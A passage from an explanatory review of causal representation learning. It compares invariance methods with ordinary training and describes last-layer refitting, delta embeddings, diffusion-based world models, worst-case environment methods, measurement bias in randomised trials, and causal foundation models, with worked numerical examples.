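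Locatello and colleagues' experiments suggested that better separation may not make a model more useful. Object-centric models, which give each object in a scene its own representation, face another difficulty because a user can crop or isolate an animal before giving the picture to a pretrained model. They should therefore be compared with a pretrained model that includes this step. In Beery and colleagues' tests and in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, a gap between easy and hard conditions remained after this step. This leaves room for a better method, but it would have to handle more than the background.

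### Where each side wins

Under equal conditions, IRM clearly performs best on the coloured digits, where one known cue reverses, the environments reveal it, and the settings can be chosen properly. On DomainBed's natural images, ERM with the same network does about as well as every specialised method. On Nastl and Hardt's tabular datasets, ordinary models that use all the columns perform best. A hospital that doesn't expect a particular cue to reverse should therefore begin with well-tuned ERM. If it knows that one scanner prints a mark on the X-rays of the sickest patients, it has a reason to try a causal method, though removing the mark would be simpler.

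These results give only partial support to the claim that large-scale pretraining is sufficient. DomainBed used a modest-sized network, the experiments on tabular data used no pretrained features, and the experiments on CausalVerse included no pretrained model for comparison. A decisive test would fit a plain classifier and a causal one to the same frozen features from one large pretrained model, then compare them under a shift that the model's training data did not contain. It would need enough environments to expose the unstable cues, at least one cue that reverses, and a rule for choosing settings that both sides accept beforehand. It should also include a shift in which no cue reverses, to measure how much the causal method hurts performance when it isn't needed.

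## Adding causal structure to a pretrained model

A developer can often keep a pretrained model and add only the causal structure that the task needs. For some tasks, a small set of well-chosen images is enough, while others require records of the factors that produced a scene, or assumptions that nobody can test.

### Refitting the last layer

The last layer of a classifier turns the network's features into a score for each class. In 2022, Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson showed that refitting this layer alone can remove much of a classifier's reliance on a shortcut.

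1. Take a trained classifier and freeze everything except its last layer.
2. Collect a small set of pictures in which the shortcut fails as often as it works, such as waterbirds and landbirds in equal numbers on water and on land.
3. Fit a new last layer to the frozen features of these pictures.

On Waterbirds and similar benchmarks, this matched or beat more complicated methods of the time.

An invented example shows why it works. Suppose the features contain two cues that err independently. The bird's shape points to the right class 90% of the time, and in the training pictures the background does so 95% of the time. The best last layer weights each cue by its log-odds,

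$$w_{\text{shape}}=\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10}=2.20,\qquad w_{\text{background}}=\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}=2.94.$$

When the cues disagree, the classifier follows the background, so it gets every waterbird on land wrong. In the balanced pictures, the background predicts the bird correctly only half the time, so refitting gives it a weight of $\ln 1=0$. With the same features, the refitted classifier is right 90% of the time on either background. In a test with the old proportions, its accuracy is also 90%, down from 95% before refitting.

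Izmailov, Kirichenko and others found later in 2022 that features from ordinary ERM were about as good for this purpose as features from methods designed to resist shortcuts, and that the choice of network and pretraining mattered more. Supporters of scaling can therefore argue that pretraining had already supplied the useful feature. But ERM on the biased pictures had not used it. Correcting that required a person who knew about the background and could find pictures of birds outside their usual setting, so the procedure can't correct a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

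A multimodal language model answers in words, so it has no small bird-classification layer to refit. The nearest equivalent is to fine-tune it on examples in which misleading cues fail. This helped the small Qwen model that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned, but the model lost 14 points on ordinary questions. Part of that loss may have the same cause as the 5-point loss in the bird example.

### Subtracting before from after

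A robot that watches people at work may need to recognise an action, such as opening, on an object it has never met. If people in its training pictures mostly open doors and close drawers, the object is a shortcut to the action. Alimisis and Diou (2025), in *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings*, remove the object by subtraction. Their model encodes a picture $x$ from before the action and a picture $\tilde x$ from after it, and passes only the difference to the classifier:

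$$\delta=\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x).$$

Suppose one feature encodes the kind of object and another how far open it is. Opening a door might change the features from $(5,0)$ to $(5,1)$, and opening a drawer from $(2,0)$ to $(2,1)$, a difference of $(0,1)$ in both cases. Training encourages similar differences for the same action and penalises differences that involve many features, in line with the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. This assumes that an action changes every object in roughly the same way, which is doubtful for, say, opening an umbrella.

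The team tested the method on the Causal Triplet benchmark. These are the accuracies for simulated single-object scenes, using the same type of pretrained vision network.

| | Familiar cases | New pairings of action and object | New kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 95% | 34% | 47% |
| Delta embeddings | 96% | 91% | 75% |

Most of the gain came from the simplest causal idea, that whatever stays the same cannot be the effect of the action. Plain subtraction, which applies this idea without either of the extra training terms, reached 67% on new kinds of object. It accounts for 20 of the 28 points gained, and the sparsity penalty for only one or two.

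On photographs from real kitchens, the version built on CLIP got 34% right for new kinds of object, compared with 24% for an ordinary CLIP classifier. It also did better on familiar objects, with 59% compared with 45%, so the gap between familiar and new objects did not shrink. The camera and the cook's hands move between real pictures, and subtraction does not remove those changes.

Alimisis and Diou also found that the model represents "open" and "close" by exactly opposite directions, and they take this as a sign that it has discovered how actions are related. But an encoder that handles both actions well will give them nearly opposite directions, because swapping the two pictures reverses the sign of their difference. Training also updated the pretrained network, so the experiment doesn't show what frozen features alone would have allowed.

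### State variables from a frozen video generator

Planning or scientific work may require recovering the variables and the causal links between them. Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026), in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, try to recover both without changing the pretrained diffusion model. They run the model backwards to turn each video frame into internal features $x_t$, and train a small map $h$ that compresses these features to a few coordinates $z_t=h(x_t)$.

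The map learns from auxiliary information, such as the time of each frame or the command that a robot received. Contrastive training makes the coordinates reflect how frames differ with this information. If the features preserve the whole physical state $s_t$, the auxiliary conditions vary enough and the variables have independent noise, then suitable training of this kind gives

$$z_{i,t}=\phi_i\big(s_{\pi(i),t}\big),$$

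so each coordinate is an invertible function $\phi_i$ of a single true variable, in an unknown order $\pi$. The arrows follow from asking which coordinates at one moment affect which at the next.

The table compares the best-documented version of the method with iVAE, an older causal method that also relies on auxiliary information. As before, MCC measures how well the variables are recovered individually, and $R^2$ measures how well they are recovered together. F1 measures how accurately the arrows are recovered.

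| Simulated videos | New method: MCC, $R^2$, F1 | iVAE: MCC, $R^2$, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Falling object | 0.69, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.71, 1.00, 0.98 |
| Robot arm | 0.68, 1.00, 0.92 | 0.68, 1.00, 0.93 |
| Walking robot | 0.63, 1.00, 0.77 | 0.63, 1.00, 0.75 |

Both methods kept nearly all the information about the state, but their coordinates matched single variables only moderately well. An MCC of 0.69 is close to what the 45-degree rotation of lighting and distance would give, but it could also come from harmless stretching, since a normally distributed variable and its cube have a correlation of only 0.77.

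The arrows are easier to find than they appear from the F1 scores, because the researchers gave every method the number of causes of each variable. In the falling-object videos, six of the nine arrows run from a variable to its own next value. Always picking those six and guessing the other three would average 0.73, the same score as one of the weaker methods. The new method's perfect score is well above that. On the robot arm, the scores of 0.92 and 0.93 are less impressive, because the same approach would get 0.79.

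Sandilya and colleagues also tested interventions by commanding the simulated walking robot to change its speed. One second after a forward command, its speed had risen by 0.046 in the simulator, while the model predicted a rise of 0.028. After a backward command, its speed had fallen by 0.013, while the model predicted a fall of 0.004. The model predicted the direction of both changes correctly but underestimated their size. A second model, fitted to the robot's true state instead of the video, made smaller errors on these commands, so some information was lost in going from video to state.

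These predictions about interventions are correct, at least in sign, but the training videos already showed the robot responding to commands of that size. The method also used measurements of the true state to translate its coordinates into speeds and heights. With such measurements, an ordinary probe on the frozen features might do as well, but the study doesn't include one. It also doesn't test large-scale pretraining, because the team trained each diffusion model on a few thousand videos of the system being analysed.

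### Preparing for the worst plausible shift

Sometimes only labelled data from a few environments are available, without balanced pictures or measurements, and the model may be used in a different environment. *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) starts from a split like the one in the ice cream example, where the guess about the hidden weather may change from town to town but the purchase rate in that weather stays the same.

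The records from the southern town show that people in shorts buy ice cream 77% of the time, but this rate combines how often it is sunny with how often they buy in each kind of weather. It could mean that 80% of the days when people wear shorts are sunny, with purchase rates of 90% on sunny days and 25% on other days. It fits equally well if half of those days are sunny and the rates are 95% and 59%. In a town where only a fifth of those days are sunny, the overall rate would be 38% under the first explanation and 66% under the second. A cautious forecaster who cannot rule out either will predict a rate between the two. Data from more towns narrow the range.

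The method does this with features. Let $A_s$ be the matrix that reads the hidden variable from the features $\phi$ in environment $s$, and $D$ the matrix that reads the label's dependence on it. A "representation transplant" from environment $s$ to $s'$ is

$$\phi\ \mapsto\ \phi+L\,(A_s-A_{s'})^{\top}\phi,\qquad A_s^{\top}L=A_{s'}^{\top}L=I,\quad D^{\top}L=0.$$

A transplant moves the features only in directions to which $D$ is insensitive, so it changes only the evidence about the hidden variable. An adversary searches for transplants that fit the training data but make the classifier fail, and the classifier then adapts to the worst case found so far. Under ideal conditions, the resulting classifier has the lowest possible worst-case loss. One condition is that every transplanted set of features could occur in the new environment, which nobody can check before data arrive from there.

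The method got 76.0% accuracy on the coloured digits when colour reversed in the test, with settings chosen on training environments only. ERM, IRM and a dozen other methods got about 10%. This is striking because IRM had failed when its settings were chosen this way. The score is also slightly above the 75% that a classifier reading every digit correctly would get. Many versions of the trained classifier made errors on 35% to 42% of pictures from the training environments but on only 22% to 30% in the test. A classifier that ignored colour would err equally often in both, so these versions had probably learned to use colour in the opposite way to the training pattern, which improves accuracy when colour reverses but lowers it otherwise.

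The digit classifier was a small network with no large-scale pretraining. For photographs and drawings, the method did start from a pretrained network. It scored 84.6% on PACS, compared with 85.5% for ERM. On OfficeHome, a collection of everyday objects in four styles, it scored 69.3%, compared with 66.5% for ERM. The ERM figures come from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's framework, not new runs. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim used a network pretrained with extra image alterations, so some of the gain on OfficeHome may come from better features. They suggest that the method helps less on PACS because style there affects what a drawing shows, which breaks the assumption that the rates stay the same.

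### Small errors that do not average out

Scientists often use a pretrained model to measure outcomes, such as how animals behave in an experiment. Even an accurate classifier can lead to a wrong estimate of a treatment's effect. Suppose a team treats half of its ants with a powder that has no effect, and all ants spend 20% of the time grooming. A classifier detects every case of grooming, but the powder's glint makes it mislabel 8% of the frames in which treated ants are not grooming. It labels 96.8% of all frames correctly, but it labels 26.4% of treated frames and 20% of untreated frames as grooming, an apparent effect of 6.4 percentage points.

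A second classifier misses a quarter of all grooming and raises a false alarm in 6.25% of the other frames, whatever the group. Its accuracy is only 90%, but its errors cancel, and it correctly reports no effect. (If the powder did have an effect, this classifier would understate it by about 31%.) In a randomised trial, the error in the estimated effect is the difference between the average errors in the two groups,

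$$\mathbb{E}[\hat Y-Y\mid T=1]-\mathbb{E}[\hat Y-Y\mid T=0],$$

where $T=1$ marks the treated ants, $Y$ is the behaviour and $\hat Y$ the classifier's output. Filming more ants makes the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the truth.

In *Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks*, Cadei and colleagues (2024) report a real trial in which they applied microparticles to garden ants and filmed nestmates grooming them. They then fine-tuned 6,480 models from leading vision networks to recognise the grooming. Models that classified the behaviour more accurately did not reliably give more accurate estimates of the treatment effect. The choice of model and the choice of frames to label both significantly affected the estimates, and a second study with synthetic pictures confirmed the pattern. This is strong evidence that good pretrained features are not enough to answer a causal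 question, even in a randomised trial, where there is no confounding to correct.

The remedy lies mostly in how researchers label the videos and check the classifier. If they label videos from only some of an experiment's conditions, the classifier can learn cues specific to those conditions. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) therefore looks for features that do not depend on how researchers chose which videos to label, but acknowledges that there was no clear algorithm yet for minimising bias in the estimated effect. In 2025, Cadei and others proposed one approach, causal lifting, which uses an experiment's recorded settings during training to keep the classifier from depending on them. A simpler safeguard is to label some random frames from both groups and compare the classifier's average error between them.

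In other experiments, researchers don't know in advance which part of a picture the treatment will change. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (2026) tests a method for such cases on synthetic pictures of cells, in which the treatment changes the blur and pictures with few cells are treated differently from the rest. The method learns a score from the pictures that tracks the treatment after adjusting for the number of cells. Average blur was 10.0 in pictures with scores below 0.2 and 34.6 in those with scores above 0.8, so the score reflected the blur. The researchers still had to specify the number of cells as the variable to adjust for.

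### When a feature can replace a variable

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, treat learned features as measurements of causal variables and ask when a feature can replace a variable in a calculation. This depends on the variable's role, and an outcome has to be measured on its own scale. Suppose a feature recovers the square of the minutes each ant spends grooming. In one group, half of the ants groom for 1 minute and half for 3, while in the other all groom for 2. Both groups average 2 minutes, but the squared values average 5 and 4, so the feature shows an effect on average grooming time that doesn't exist.

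A confounder does not have to be recovered on its original scale. If age influences both treatment and grooming, an analyst compares ants of the same age, and matching on squared age would give the same comparisons. Several confounders can even stay mixed together, provided no information is lost. The ambiguity that identifiability theorems leave is therefore harmless for some analyses but invalidates others, and an analysis often doesn't need a method to recover every variable separately.

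Yao and colleagues also propose a score, T-MEX, for checking whether each feature measures only what it should. For each feature and each causal variable, a statistical test checks whether the feature still depends on that variable once the other variables are known. The score is the number of test results that differ from what the analysis requires. With one feature for grooming and one for lighting, there are four tests. If the grooming feature also depends on the lighting, the score rises by one. For a correct pair of features, tests with a 5% false-alarm rate and perfect power would give an average score of at most 0.1.

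The score would detect a classifier that reacts to powder instead of grooming, but it needs true values for all the variables, at least in a sample. It counts a trivial leak the same as a serious one. It also ignores the scale of a feature, so a feature that recorded minutes squared would get a perfect score and still give the wrong average effect. The score works best alongside a direct comparison of errors.

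### Causal systems as training data

Causal foundation models put the structure somewhere else. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, define these as networks that learn from a great many simulated causal systems and then estimate effects in new datasets without further training. At each training step, a program draws a causal system $\psi$, generates a table of ordinary records $\mathcal D$ from it, and asks for an effect. The network receives only the records, but the program can compute the right answer from $\psi$. One version of the training loss is

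$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln q_\theta\big(\mu_t(x;\psi)\mid x,t,\mathcal D\big)\big],$$

where $\mu_t(x;\psi)$ is the average outcome of giving treatment $t$ to individuals with characteristics $x$, and $q_\theta$ is the probability density that the network assigns to it. Afterwards a user supplies a real table, and the network returns an estimate with its uncertainty in a single pass. An analyst would otherwise have to choose, fit and tune an estimator for each new problem.

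The network cannot recover causal information that the records lack. The two stork models produce the same records but imply different effects of releasing storks, zero and one. If the simulations contain both systems equally often, the network can do no better than rate the two answers equally likely, even with records from a million countries. If its designers left out systems with hidden causes, it will confidently answer "one". Many applications assume that there are no hidden confounders, and Stith and colleagues stress that this assumption is untestable in practice. The causal assumption is now made by the designer who chooses the simulations rather than the analyst who chooses the method, and a user may not notice it.

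Critics of explicit causal methods can count this as a success for their general approach. Stith and colleagues report that one network, trained at scale, replaces a collection of specialised estimators and matches or outperforms the leading ones. This approach is also close to what Sutton recommends, since the network has to learn how to correct for a confounder without anyone programming the correction.

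But the result counts against the stronger view that causal structure is unnecessary. General-purpose networks for tables also learn from simulated datasets, but only to predict, and two causal foundation models outperformed them on causal problems in tests by the causal models' developers. This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the causal part of the training and suggests that it helps, though the evidence would be more convincing from an independent team. These models also receive tables with named variables, so they don't address the original problem of causal representation learning, which is getting from pixels to variables.

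### The least structure for each use

The table assumes that a good pretrained model is available and lists what somebody still has to supply.

| Use | Least structure needed |
|---|---|
| Recognising things in conditions that are common in the pretraining data | None, apart from a small labelled sample to check the accuracy |
| Removing a known shortcut | A small set of examples in which the shortcut fails, and a new last layer |
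| Recognising an action on unfamiliar objects | Pictures from before and after the action |
| Preparing for an unseen environment in which a cue may reverse | Data from several labelled environments, and an assumption about what stays the same |
| Finding the variables that drive a video, and the arrows between them | Auxiliary information such as time or commands, and some true measurements to name the variables |
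| Measuring an outcome in a randomised trial | Labels from every treatment group, and a check that the average errors are equal |
| Estimating an effect from ordinary records | Records of all the important confounders, with a standard estimator or a causal foundation model |
| Estimating an effect when an important confounder is missing | An experiment, or a further causal assumption that can replace one |
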